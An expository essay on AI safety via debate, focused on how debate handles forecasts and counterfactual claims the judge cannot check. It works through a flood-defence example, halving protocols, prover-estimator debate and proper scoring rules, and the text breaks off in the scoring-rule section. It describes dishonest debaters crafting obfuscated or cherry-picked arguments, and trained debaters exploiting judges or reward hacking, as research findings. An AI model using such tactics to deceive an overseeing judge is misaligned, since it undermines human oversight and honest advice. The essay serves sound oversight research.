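# Forecasts and counterfactuals in AI debate: claims the judge cannot check directly

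## Why a debate has to end in something the judge can check

AI safety via debate is a method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot find, or even check, without help. Two AI systems argue over an answer, a judge who knows less than either of them picks a winner, and the winner gets the reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is one approach to scalable oversight, which Buhl, Pfau and colleagues describe in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) as the problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback when human judges have limited skill and time.

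Researchers have mostly tested debate on questions whose answers someone already knows, such as which digit an image shows or how to solve a physics puzzle. But people would also want a very capable adviser's help with many questions whose answers nobody knows. A government may want to know what a policy will do over fifty years, or what would have happened if it had chosen differently. Nobody can check the forecast when the judge gives a verdict, and nobody can ever observe what the rejected alternative would have done. Debate has trouble with both questions because of how it reaches a verdict.

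### The rules of the game

Irving and colleagues start with how people can supervise tasks of increasing difficulty. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling pictures. They cannot demonstrate a backflip in a simulated robot's body, but they can recognise a good one. For harder tasks, an answer may have flaws too subtle for a person to spot. The person then needs a second system to point out the flaw, and perhaps a reply from the first to show that the supposed flaw isn't one. Debate continues this exchange until the person has enough information to decide.

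The simplest version runs as follows.

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum: one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

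The judge's instructions can be as short as picking the debater who "said the most useful true thing". The two debaters can be copies of one model that learns by playing against itself, which is how DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned Go. After training, the model can state its answer, as in step 2, without a debate. Any benefit from the debate comes from its effect on which answers the model learned to give.

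The proposal rests on the claim that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question that has to be answered separately for each setting. Where the claim holds, a debater's best strategy is to start with an answer it can defend against an equally capable opponent.

### How an argument narrows to a leaf claim

"AI safety via debate" first illustrates the method with the question of where to go on vacation. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. The judge can compare the two destinations, and Bob is ahead because Bali sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks.

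The debate ends when one side sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. The judge's feeling of certainty is no reason to stop, since she may already have felt certain twice, of Bali before she remembered her passport and of Alaska before she heard about the faster service. The debaters have followed a single line of argument instead of listing everything that bears on the choice, such as the beaches or the temperature in February. A broad question about holidays has become a question about how long it takes to get a passport. Irving and colleagues are strict about staying on that line. If Alice answers the suggestion of Bali by switching to Hawaii, Bob should win, because Bali was enough to defeat Alaska.

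A leaf claim is the small claim at which a debate stops, and which the judge settles directly. The name comes from picturing all possible arguments and replies as a tree, in which one debate follows a single path from the root to a leaf.

Go is a clearer example of the same narrowing. A novice cannot tell whether a move by AlphaZero is good, but she can watch two copies of the program play out the rest of the game and then count the score. Whether the move was best depends on every game that could have followed it, yet one game between strong players is evidence about all of them.

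*Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of OpenAI's debate experiments in late 2019, gives an example. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. It has to put the extra prime somewhere, so it claims five primes up to 10, when there are four. When challenged again, it claims two primes above 5 and up to 10. The judge checks 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, finds only the 7, and rejects both this claim and the original one. If each round halves the range, about twenty rounds are enough to search a million numbers. Irving and colleagues use the same halving to check a long simulation, but only a deterministic one.

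They also put the idea in the language of complexity theory. Replace the human judge by a fast algorithm H that reads the question *q* and the debaters' statements and returns 1 or 0. With one statement *x* from Alice and one reply *y* from Bob, Alice can win exactly when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, when she has a statement to which Bob has no successful reply. More rounds add more alternations of "there is" and "for every". If the number of rounds may grow in proportion to some fixed power of the question's length, optimal play answers every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and possibly an enormous amount of time. A weak judge thus supervises far stronger debaters, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) still summarises the method in these terms, as the reduction of a difficult question to disagreements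 that a limited judge can resolve. But the theorem takes H for granted. H has to return the right verdict quickly, from the question and the statements, on the day of the debate.

The possibility of checking a leaf claim deters lying even when nobody checks it. Irving and colleagues built a game in which two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about it to a judge who does not see it. Each may reveal one pixel to the judge over the whole game. Alice says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. If Bob knows that the pixel is some other colour, he can reveal it and win, so if he doesn't, he in effect concedes that she is right. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, build this threat into their mathematical model of debate. Their judge may run one "experiment" at the end of the argument to learn something about the actual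 world. They then leave lies about checkable facts out of the analysis, reasoning that an opponent would point out the lie, the judge would test it, and the liar would lose.

### Four kinds of claim

A debate helps the judge only if it ends in something the judge can check. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a coin. Two debaters can argue at length about whether it came up heads, but the argument is useless to the judge if nobody ever uncovers the coin. They make this point about questions too large to show the judge in full, where the debaters reveal small pieces and the judge must be able to trust that the pieces are real. Their one machine experiment met that condition. An honest debater and a liar chose which pixels of a handwritten digit to reveal, and the liar had to commit to its false answer beforehand. The liar could choose misleading pixels but could not invent any. The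 judge named the digit correctly 88.9 per cent of the time after seeing six pixels chosen this way, compared with 59.4 per cent after seeing six random pixels.

Debate fails on the covered coin because a debater can say the same things whether the coin shows heads or tails, and the judge goes by what the debaters say. The debater who argues for heads therefore has the same chance *p* of winning whichever way the coin landed. Training rewards whichever answer the judge finds easier to believe.

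What is needed to check a claim depends on the claim and on the judge's resources. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the judge can make a small, fixed number of queries to an "oracle", which stands for human judgement together with any outside source that can be queried, such as a search engine, a camera or a sensor. Claims fall into four kinds, according to whether and when such a source could provide an answer.

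- Some claims are checkable now. The judge can look at the pixel, count the score, or open the document that a debater cites.
- Some are checkable at a cost. The answer is there for anyone who will pay for it before the verdict. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a long contract drafted by a language model: experts could read every clause, but not for every training example. The cost may also be danger, and Kovařík and Carey allow for experiments with harmful side effects.
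- Some are checkable only later. Forecasts belong here. A forecast has a resolution, the point at which the outcome becomes known, and no expense brings that date forward.
- Some are never checkable. Counterfactual claims belong here: claims about what would happen, or would have happened, under an action that nobody took.

The statistician Paul Holland gave the standard account of why counterfactual claims stay out of reach. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, writes Y<sub>t</sub>(u) for the result that a unit *u* would show under a treatment *t*, and Y<sub>c</sub>(u) for the result that it would show under the alternative *c*. The effect of the treatment on that unit is the difference

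Y<sub>t</sub>(u) − Y<sub>c</sub>(u),

and nobody can observe both terms. A particular ten-year-old spends the year on the new arithmetic course or on the standard one. Her test score at the end of the year gives one of the two numbers, and the other never comes into existence. Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Forty years on, *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (2026) still opens with it and describes the counterfactual as permanently missing.

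Holland gave two ways around the problem. The first is to assume that a thing behaves the same way from one minute to the next, as someone does when she flicks a light switch and feels sure that the room would otherwise have stayed dark. Where that kind of assumption is too bold, a researcher can give the new course to some children and the standard course to others and compare the averages. This lets her estimate the average effect over many children, but not the effect on any one child. Both methods depend on assumptions that the data cannot test, and the second also needs many similar cases, whereas a judge ruling on one country's climate policy has only one.

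### A reward that does not wait

Debate appealed as a way to train AI on long-run questions because the trainer could give the reward at once. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, compare several proposals for safe AI by diagramming what each system's reward depends on. Their example for debate is how best to solve climate change, if the aim is a healthy climate in a hundred years. In principle, one could follow a system's advice for a century and then decide whether to reward it, but that would probably be too slow for training, and following bad advice would do substantial harm. In debate, two systems propose plans and attack each other's, the user decides which made the better case, and the systems are rewarded immediately.

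Rewarding a debater before the outcome occurs also removes one incentive to bring about the outcome it predicts. Everitt and colleagues describe this incentive in ordinary question-answering systems. Suppose a system is rewarded for predicting share prices correctly, and traders trust it. If it predicts that a company will be worthless within a week, the traders sell, the company collapses, and the system receives full reward for accuracy.

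Everitt and colleagues caution that, in their climate example, nobody can guarantee that the winning answer is correct. The reward depends on the judge's opinion, so the trainer can give it without waiting a hundred years, and the climate a century from now has no effect on which debater gets it. If the argument narrows to something the judge can check today, the facts constrain her opinion, but if it narrows to a forecast, the reward rests on her opinion alone.

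The more formal work on debate does not close this gap. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard plans as arguably the most important case for safety: a model proposes a plan and argues, over many steps, that carrying it out will have the desired result. Their theorems cover solutions that people could have verified by extremely extensive reflection. Debate lets the judge verify such a solution with much less work, but the judge learns nothing about the plan's result that the reflection would have missed. Buhl and colleagues, who sketch how a developer might argue that a debate-trained research system is safe, openly take a similar step. They compare the system's answers with the output of an imaginary procedure that would expand every argument and ask a human judge at every leaf, and they assume that this procedure is mostly right. They use this comparison because oversight is needed where nobody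 can compare the answers with the truth. They expect random errors by the judges to average out over training but not systematic ones, and a shared human bias about the distant future is a systematic error.

Judging errors may also do more damage in debate than in ordinary machine learning. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) model debaters who see only the judge's verdict after each round, never the true answer. By contrast, a learner who sees the answers, *k* of them wrong, makes about *k* extra mistakes in the long run. Lechner and colleagues show that for any constant *d* above 1, a learner can master some debate problems with *d* mistakes if the judge never errs, but on those same problems *k* wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes that grows at least in proportion to *d* times *k*. With *d* at 10, five wrong verdicts could mean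 something like fifty mistakes. This is a worst case, and plenty of problems may be milder. But the model also assumes that an error-free judge could certify the true answer, and it is hard to see who could do that for a forecast that has not resolved.

Experiments also suggest that a debate has to end in something the judge can check, though so far they have used easier questions. *Writeup* could define success as judges picking the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes' reading, because its questions came from a book of physics problems with known answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a weaker model judged a stronger one, and debate training reduced reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task well. But the paper also concludes that, with current models and rules, debaters will learn to exploit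 the judge unless the designers restrict what they can do. It adds that results may differ on tasks that involve value judgements or where correctness is ambiguous. A thirty-year forecast is a hard case of this kind, because the people running the experiment could not tell whether the judge had been exploited.

### A sea wall or a wetland

Suppose a coastal city has to choose between two flood defences, a sea wall (plan A) and a belt of restored wetlands (plan B). Let F be a flood that costs the city more than 1 billion dollars within the next thirty years. The true chance of F is 0.20 if the city builds the wall and 0.35 if it restores the wetlands, but nobody in the city knows these numbers. The mayor asks two AI debaters which plan to choose. Alice argues for the wall and Bob for the wetlands, and a judge with no training in engineering has to pick the winner this afternoon.

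The argument contains all four kinds of claim. The city already holds a soil survey of the shoreline, so the judge can check now what the survey records. Checking whether a model of the wall would withstand storm waves in a test tank would take, say, some months and a laboratory's fee. Whether F happens under the plan the city adopts can be checked only later, in thirty years at most. Whether F would have happened under the plan the city rejects can never be checked. If Alice wins and the city builds the wall, nobody will see whether F would have happened with the wetlands, though the 0.35 chance of it should have worried Bob. Even the outcome under the chosen plan will be poor evidence of whether the judge chose well, because thirty years without such a flood is the likelier result under either plan, with a chance of 0.80 behind the wall and 0.65 behind the wetlands.

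Bob says that the ground along the shore is too soft to carry a wall. Alice replies that the survey found firm clay along the whole route. The judge opens the survey, sees that Alice is right, and awards her the debate. By the rules this is a good debate, because a large question has come down to a leaf claim, the judge has checked it, and a false statement has lost. The judge has also learned something relevant, since a wall on soft ground would be a worse choice. But the mayor asked about floods, and if the true chances of a flood had been the other way round, 0.35 with the wall and 0.20 with the wetlands, the survey could still have been the same and the judge would have given the same verdict.

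## Splitting a forecast into smaller claims, and where chance breaks the method

In the flood debate, the judge settled a claim about soil because the argument happened to lead there. To settle the forecast itself more directly, debaters could run a model of the coast through the thirty years and argue about what happens in it. The judge could never follow the whole run, but she doesn't need to if the debaters can narrow their disagreement to one step.

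### Halving a simulation

Irving and colleagues describe a way to split a forecast into smaller claims for simulations with no randomness. Suppose that, in the simulation, the belt of wetlands is 400 metres wide today and loses 5 metres every year, so it is 360 metres wide after eight years. Alice, who wants the city to build the wall, claims it will be 355 metres wide.

1. Alice states the end and the midpoint: 355 metres after eight years, 380 after four.
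2. Bob says which half contains the error. The belt really is 380 metres wide after four years, so he picks years five to eight.
3. Alice states the middle of that half: 365 metres after six years. The true width is 370, so Bob picks years five and six.
4. Alice says 375 metres after five years, which is true. Bob picks year six.
5. Alice is now claiming that the belt shrank from 375 to 365 metres in one year. The judge knows the rule, does the subtraction and rejects the claim.

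Bob could have found Alice's lie wherever she placed it. Both debaters accept the starting width. If the final width is wrong, either the midpoint is wrong and the error lies in the first half, or the midpoint is right and the error lies in the second. So one half always starts with a correct width and ends with a wrong one, and Bob can keep choosing that half until it is one step long. Eight steps take three rounds of halving, and a thousand take ten. Bob has to be able to run the model himself to know which half to choose, but the judge only has to know the rule for one year.

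She has then checked Alice's claim against the model's rule, but halving does not show whether real wetlands lose 5 metres a year.

### Noise that a liar can choose

Suppose the model now includes storms. Each year has a one in ten chance of a severe storm, and ten storm years in a row would wash the belt away. Alice claims that after ten years the belt is gone and the city has flooded. She reports five storms in the first five years as the midpoint. Whichever half Bob picks at each step, he ends at a single year with a storm. The judge will see nothing wrong with that year, since storms strike one year in ten. But the chance of a storm in all ten years is 0.1^10, or 1 in 10 billion.

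Irving and colleagues point out this weakness in their own protocol. Halving works because a history with a false ending must contain a false step. When the steps are random, a history can be very unrepresentative without containing a false step, so Bob has no error to identify.

Bob could multiply the ten chances together for the judge, but a tiny product doesn't prove much. If the model sorted each year's weather into ten equally likely grades, every possible ten-year history would have a chance of 1 in 10 billion, including the most ordinary ones. Bob has to show that Alice's history is unusual, and he can't do that by pointing to any single year.

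Irving and colleagues consider a few replies, one of which is to fix the random seed, the number from which a computer generates all its "random" draws, and make it part of the question. The simulation is then deterministic, so the weather is settled before the debate starts and halving works again. But they question whether AI systems could learn to play this game. The debaters would have to work out exactly what follows from one particular seed, and in a chaotic system a tiny early difference can grow into a large one.

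One seed also gives only one future, but the mayor wants to know the chance of a flood. The debaters would have to settle the outcomes of many seeded runs and count the floods. Alice might claim that 205 runs out of 1,024 end in a flood, and Bob could challenge that count by repeatedly halving the set of runs, as he would with a false count of primes. Ten halvings narrow the dispute to one run, and five more narrow it to one of that run's thirty years. Irving and colleagues note that even simple statistics make a debate longer in this way, and that the debaters need to specify groups of runs in terms the judge can understand.

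Bob could instead point out that the total number of storms is implausibly high. About one storm is expected in ten years, and only about 1.3 per cent of runs have four or more, so Alice's ten storms expose her lie. But she can lie more carefully. Suppose the belt needs a year to recover, so that storms in two successive years destroy it. Alice can then report just two storms, in years six and seven. About 19 per cent of runs have exactly two storms, so her total looks normal. Only 8 per cent of runs have storms in successive years, but she can present one of these whenever it suits her. Irving and colleagues do not believe there is always a quantity that would expose such a lie.

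Bob can instead show a rival history with no storms and the belt intact. About 35 per cent of runs look like that, so his is at least as plausible as Alice's. This may convince the judge that sample histories cannot answer the question. But the same reply works against an honest debater. The true chance of the billion-dollar flood behind the wall is 0.20, so if an honest Alice shows a typical run without a flood, Bob can always find one with a flood. A judge who has seen one of each cannot tell whether the chance is 0.20 or 0.35. Irving and colleagues left this problem open.

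The same paper also suggests an idea that forms part of later protocols. When an argument combines several weak pieces of evidence, the debaters could state how confident they are in each, so that an opponent can attack a weak piece only if the stated confidence is too high.

### Agreeing on the odds before the draw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues presented doubly-efficient debate at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024. It is called doubly efficient because the judge does very little work and the number of steps an honest debater needs grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, even against an opponent who computes for exponentially longer. In the version for random processes, the debaters go through the computation step by step.

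1. Alice states the probability of the next event, given everything so far. For a storm in year one she says 0.1.
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two and drop any whole number, so the result is random as long as one of them chose at random.
3. If the result is no higher than Alice's probability, the storm happens.
4. At any step Bob may stop the debate and dispute Alice's probability. The judge then puts that one question to the human raters, or to whatever other source she has, many times over. Alice loses if the share of yes answers is too far from her number, and otherwise wins.
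5. If Bob never stops the debate, the last step gives the verdict.

Alice can no longer choose the weather. To get ten storms in a row, she would need extraordinary luck or would have to put the chance of a storm far above 0.1, which Bob would challenge.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions exclude any study with a clear flaw. Alice leaves one out and says there is a 3/4 chance that a person would call it clearly flawed. If Bob objects, the question goes to human raters, and Alice wins if close to three quarters of them call the study clearly flawed. The 3/4 describes how people's answers vary, which suits a question of judgment but not a forecast of a storm. If a hundred people say whether a storm will strike in 2041, the share who say yes is not the chance of a storm. The protocol also allows answers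 from nature, such as measurements, but the judge has to be able to draw many answers to the same question, and 2041 will happen only once. She can draw from past years if she is willing to assume that the future will resemble them.

Small errors can also add up over a computation of *T* steps, where an error of around 1/*T* in each probability can change the final answer substantially. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the computation is K-Lipschitz, meaning that changing every probability by at most δ changes the probability of the final answer by less than Kδ. The judge's work grows with K², so the protocol saves her effort only when K is well below the square root of *T*.

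A question about whether something will happen at any time in thirty years does badly on this test. If the yearly chance of a disastrous flood is 1.4 per cent, the thirty-year chance is about 0.35, the true figure for the wetlands. If the yearly chance is 0.7 per cent, the thirty-year chance is about 0.19. An error of 0.7 percentage points in the yearly chance therefore produces an error of about 15 points over thirty years. K is about 25 here, while the square root of thirty is less than 6. The published method would require the judge to collect about 12 billion answers to one disputed question, and about 20 million even if K were 1. These constants come from a proof, and a practical version would presumably need far fewer answers, but the number would still grow with K².

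The protocol also returns a yes or a no, and its guarantee covers only computations that output yes more than two thirds of the time or less than one third. A flood chance of 0.35 falls between these limits, so the debaters would have to recast the question. They could, for instance, simulate the thirty years fifty times and answer yes if fourteen or more runs flood. The answer would then be yes about 88 per cent of the time if the chance of a flood is 0.35, and about 11 per cent of the time if it is 0.20. An honest debater is guaranteed to win at least three debates in five, and the trainer has to repeat the debate and take the majority to do better.

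Doubly-efficient debate also requires the debaters to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check from beginning to end, given enough time. In the flood debate, that means writing out every year of every run, with reasons for each probability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a key requirement and a limitation. They leave open what to do when a very capable system reaches an answer by a route that no person could check even in full.

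### Arguments too hard to refute

Everything is written out because halving has a second weakness, which appears even when nothing is random. Bob has to know which half is false. A dishonest debater can exploit this with an obfuscated argument, a false argument split into steps so hard that the opponent knows an error exists but cannot find it. Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that such arguments had emerged unplanned in earlier debate experiments.

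Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, use prime numbers to show how a debater can split a false claim so that her opponent can't find the flawed part. Take a number that is the product of two enormous primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime but doesn't find the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong, but he would have to find a factor to choose the right range, so he can only guess. If each round divides the chosen range into ten and only one part holds the flaw, he will reach it after five rounds in about one debate out of 100,000.

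Alice could do the same with the wetlands, making a hundred technical claims about sediment, roots and salt to support her conclusion that they will fail. Bob may have good reason to reject that conclusion, because similar wetlands have held on other coasts, but still be unable to say which of the hundred claims is wrong.

### Prover-estimator debate

In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, splits a claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice chooses where the debate goes next and earns a reward for showing that Bob's probabilities are wrong. The rounds count down from *d* to 0, and the stakes rise with each round.

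1. Alice answers yes or no. Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw comes up yes with that probability, and Alice receives a small opening reward if the draw matches her answer.
2. Alice bets that Bob's probability *p* for the current claim is too low (*a* = 1), too high (*a* = −1) or about right (*a* = 0).
3. She splits the claim into *q* subclaims, with a rule that gives the answer to the claim once the answers to the subclaims are known.
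4. Bob gives probabilities for the answers to the subclaims. A random draw picks a set of answers according to his probabilities, and the rule turns them into *M*, which is 1 for yes or 0 for no.
5. In round *k*, Alice receives r<sup>k</sup> · a · (M − p), and Bob loses the same amount. Here *r* is a number no greater than 1.
6. Alice picks one subclaim. It becomes the current claim, with the probability that Bob gave it, and the next round begins.
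7. In round 0 the judge answers the remaining claim herself, and Alice receives a · (judge's answer − p).

In every round but the last, Alice bets that Bob has contradicted himself because his probabilities for the subclaims don't fit the one he gave for the whole claim. His probability is compared with something outside the debate only in the last round. In that round, Alice must also supply the evidence afresh without seeing the rest of the debate, so she cannot tailor it to the argument.

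The protocol works for an honest Alice only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims do not overturn the main conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number ρ, and a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. If Bob's probability for each subclaim is within ε of the truth, his probability for the main claim must be within ρε of the truth. Suppose the main claim holds only if all *q* subclaims hold. Bob can then say that exactly one of them is false and that each is false with probability ε. This lowers the main claim's probability by *q*ε, so ρ equals *q*. If the main claim instead holds whenever most of the subclaims do, ρ is at most 2, however many subclaims there are. The reward factor *r* is 1/ρ.

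For example, Alice claims that the ground along the shore can carry a wall and offers three pieces of evidence: the soil survey, some old boreholes and a test pile. The claim holds if at least two of the three support it, and all three do. With ρ = 1.5 and one round of splitting, the opening reward is at most 0.44, and the stakes are 0.67 in the splitting round and 1 in the judge's round.

If Bob is honest he puts every probability at 1, and Alice collects only the opening reward. Suppose he tries to cheat her by opening at 0.4. He can stick to his story by saying that each pair of pieces has a 0.2 chance of failing together. This is consistent with 0.4 for the claim, but it puts each single piece at 0.6, and the judge will find that the piece Alice picks is sound. Or he can go back to the truth when Alice splits the claim, and then he contradicts his opening. Alice's average winnings are:

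| What Bob does | Opening | Splitting round | Judge's round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth throughout | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Opens at 0.4 and stays consistent | 0.18 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Opens at 0.4, then tells the truth | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.58 |

Lying costs Bob 0.13 either way, since the rising stakes make up for whatever Alice lost early on.

When the number isn't prime, Bob knows this from the quick test, so he opens at 0 and Alice's opening reward is zero. She splits her false claim into ten ranges. Suppose only one range holds a factor and neither debater can tell which. Bob says that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This is consistent with his opening of 0 and gives each subclaim a 0.9 probability of being true. If Alice picks one and bets that 0.9 is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and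 loses 0.9 one time in ten. Her expected gain is zero, so Bob has beaten the obfuscated argument without finding the factor.

### A correction to the stability condition

The first version of the paper defined stability with conditional probabilities, the probability of each subclaim given the answers to the earlier ones. The July 2026 version instead uses marginal probabilities, which are not conditioned on those answers.

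For example, suppose all three pieces of evidence about the ground are sound, but Bob says there is a 2 per cent chance that all three are wrong together. He still puts each piece at 98 per cent on its own, so Alice can win at most 0.02 by disputing one. But given that the first piece is wrong, he puts the other two at 0, which is as far from the truth as possible. The new definition counts this as a small change. The old one did not, so an argument could pass as stable without being protected against it.

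As a result, ρ is at least 1 for any argument whose conclusion depends at all on its subclaims, because Bob can always claim a small chance that everything fails at once. The old definition assumed a ρ between 0 and 1, so that errors shrank on their way up the argument. Stability now means only that errors do not grow too fast. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the British government's AI Security Institute, still gives the older condition and includes the question of whether there is a better one.

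### What the two guarantees say

Completeness is the guarantee for an honest Alice. If she can answer every subclaim in her argument correctly, and the argument is stable, then her average reward is at least r<sup>d+1</sup> against any Bob, however much computing power he has. Soundness is the guarantee against a dishonest Alice. For any strategy she adopts, there is a Bob who holds her average reward to at most

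r<sup>d+1</sup> × (the share of questions she answers correctly) + η,

where η is a margin that Bob can make as small as he likes by computing more. Soundness does not require stability. If an honest Alice has only a fragile argument, Bob can beat her by giving slightly low probabilities to many subclaims, and the debate fails to reward a true answer. A dishonest Alice gains nothing from making her argument fragile.

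Together, the two guarantees imply that training should push Alice towards correct answers. The result assumes that Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then responds as well as he can. If Alice can answer her subclaims on all but a fraction ε of questions, and has a stable argument on all but a fraction ε, then at equilibrium she answers less than a fraction 5ε of the questions wrongly. Stability also determines how long training takes. With ten subclaims and five rounds, choosing subclaims at random would find a single hidden flaw in one debate out of 100,000. With a ρ of 2, the trainer needs on the order of 32 debates.

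A long chain of events gets little of this benefit. If Alice splits a simulation into two halves, both have to be right, so ρ is 2 in every round. Splitting a thousand steps down to single steps takes ten rounds, and 2 to the tenth power is about a thousand, so she saves nothing. A forecast of a sequence of events is among the worst cases for this method, while one that rests on many separate reasons is among the best.

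Debaters can sometimes turn a fragile argument into a stable one by offering several pieces of independent evidence for each claim and taking a vote. If they rely on this technique, safety depends on the evidence being independent, which the protocol cannot check. UK AISI warns that an AI system could offer many pieces of evidence that look independent but all come from one source. Five flood studies that use the same storm record would be an example. UK AISI also expects that most real arguments contain at least one fragile step. For instance, before the debaters can offer any evidence about the flood, someone has to decide whether a billion dollars means today's dollars or those of 2056, and a mistake there could invalidate the rest of the argument.

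Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, reach a similar condition with only one AI system. They doubt that two equally able debaters will be available and that one of them will be truthful. In their protocols, a single system has to convince a weak checker, who looks at a sample of the judge's answers. This works if the result would stay the same even if a small fraction of those answers were wrong. If that fraction is 1 per cent, one of their protocols needs on the order of a hundred checks, however long the computation. If the result depends on every answer being right, the checker has to check them all, so removing the second debater does not solve the problem of the long chain of events. They suggest asking several people each question and taking the majority answer, which helps against careless mistakes but not against a mistake that most people share.

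### Whether training finds the honest answer

The soundness theorem shows that a good Bob exists. Brown-Cohen and colleagues build him by a procedure that starts with even odds and corrects them whenever Alice could tell them from the truth. Nobody can run this procedure, because it needs the true answers at every step and getting them would take exponentially long. They do prove that the resulting Bob would be small. His size also grows with 2<sup>3q</sup>, so the number of subclaims in each split has to stay small.

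In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to find such a Bob by ordinary training. They describe their experiment as the first end-to-end test of the protocol. They used two copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, and multiple-choice questions about long passages of text. Larger models stood in for the judge and decided the final claims by majority vote. They updated Bob in every round of training and Alice in every fifth, so that Bob could adapt to her, as the theory requires. The debates consistently failed to produce truthful reasoning. The trained models either exploited weaknesses in Bob's estimates or settled into exchanges that conveyed nothing.

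Guan and Hou argue that small scale is not the only cause and that gradient training doesn't reliably find the equilibrium in the theorem. Results from a model of this size are weak evidence about much larger ones. Guan and Hou also departed from the protocol by training Bob on the squared error between his probabilities and the judge's answer to each subclaim, so he learned from labels and not from Alice's bets. Still, the result bears on the least supported part of the theory, since no theorem guarantees that training will reach the equilibrium.

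The guarantees are also averages over many questions, which limits their use for a single decision, such as the city's decision about its shoreline. Brown-Cohen and colleagues claim that the judge's payoffs reward correct answers in the long run, but not that she can tell who is right in any particular debate.

### Relative to the judge

All these theorems define the correct answer through the judge. A claim counts as true if a full check of the argument, with the judge's answer at every leaf, would come out as yes. The guarantees don't cover whether her answers are right.

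Suppose the city's flood record covers 140 years and contains one billion-dollar flood, and the judge settles disputes about yearly chances by drawing from that record. The sea has risen since the record began, and the true yearly chance of such a flood behind the wetlands is now 1.4 per cent. If Alice states 1.4 per cent in doubly-efficient debate, Bob stops her. The judge then draws from the record and finds about 0.7 per cent, so Alice loses. If she states 0.7 per cent, which is the honest answer under the theorem's definition, she is safe, and the debate goes on to imply a thirty-year chance of about 0.19 instead of 0.35.

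Alice could argue that the record is out of date, and a good judge might take this seriously. The dispute would then narrow to how much the rising sea has changed the odds, and the judge's answer would decide it. More argument can give the judge better evidence, but the debate still ends with a question she has to answer herself. A condition like K-Lipschitz only limits how much her errors can change the forecast. With a K of 25, an error of one percentage point in each yearly chance could shift the forecast by up to 25 points.

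Irving asks separately whether the full reasoning, carried out at length without the shortcut of debate, would be safe, and whether training for debate produces the same result. If people are systematically biased, the full reasoning can be unsafe, and a perfect debate would reproduce its mistakes. UK AISI adds that the current theorems guarantee nothing for problems where no perfect answer exists. It hopes for a weaker guarantee that debate would at least return the model's honest best guess. A forecast seems to be such a problem, because when the chance of a flood is 0.35, neither "it will flood" nor "it won't" is the correct answer today.

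In both of these protocols, the trainer sets the debaters' rewards on the day of the debate, so the rewards don't depend on whether the forecast turns out to be right. If the city restores the wetlands and the flood comes in year twelve, neither Alice's nor Bob's reward changes.

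## Proper scoring rules and the outcomes they need

A trainer can make a debater's reward depend on whether the flood happens by waiting for the outcome and scoring the forecast against it. A formula turns the stated probability and the outcome into a loss. Forecasting contests have worked this way for years, and developers now train AI forecasters with the same formulas. The method needs a formula under which forecasters expect the lowest loss when they state the probability they believe, and outcomes to score against, usually a great many.

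### Why honesty has the lowest expected loss

The most common formula is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability *q* and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a flood a probability of 0.20 scores 0.64 if the flood happens and 0.04 if it doesn't.

Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability is *p* and reports *q*. She expects to lose (1 − q)² with probability *p* and q² with probability 1 − p, which comes to

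p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (p − q)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) reflects how uncertain the event is, and her report does not affect it. The term (p − q)² is zero if she reports her belief and positive otherwise, so on average she does best by being honest. Statisticians call a formula with this property a proper scoring rule.

Suppose Bob wants the city to choose the wetlands. He correctly believes that the probability of a flood behind them is 0.35, but he reports 0.20. His expected loss is 0.0225 + 0.2275 = 0.25. An honest report would have reduced it to 0.2275, so the lie adds 0.0225.

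Some reasonable-looking formulas lack this property. If the trainer penalized Bob by the absolute difference between his report and the outcome, rather than by its square, he would expect to lose 0.455 by reporting 0.35 and only 0.35 by reporting 0. He would do best to report 0, although he thinks the probability of a flood is 0.35.

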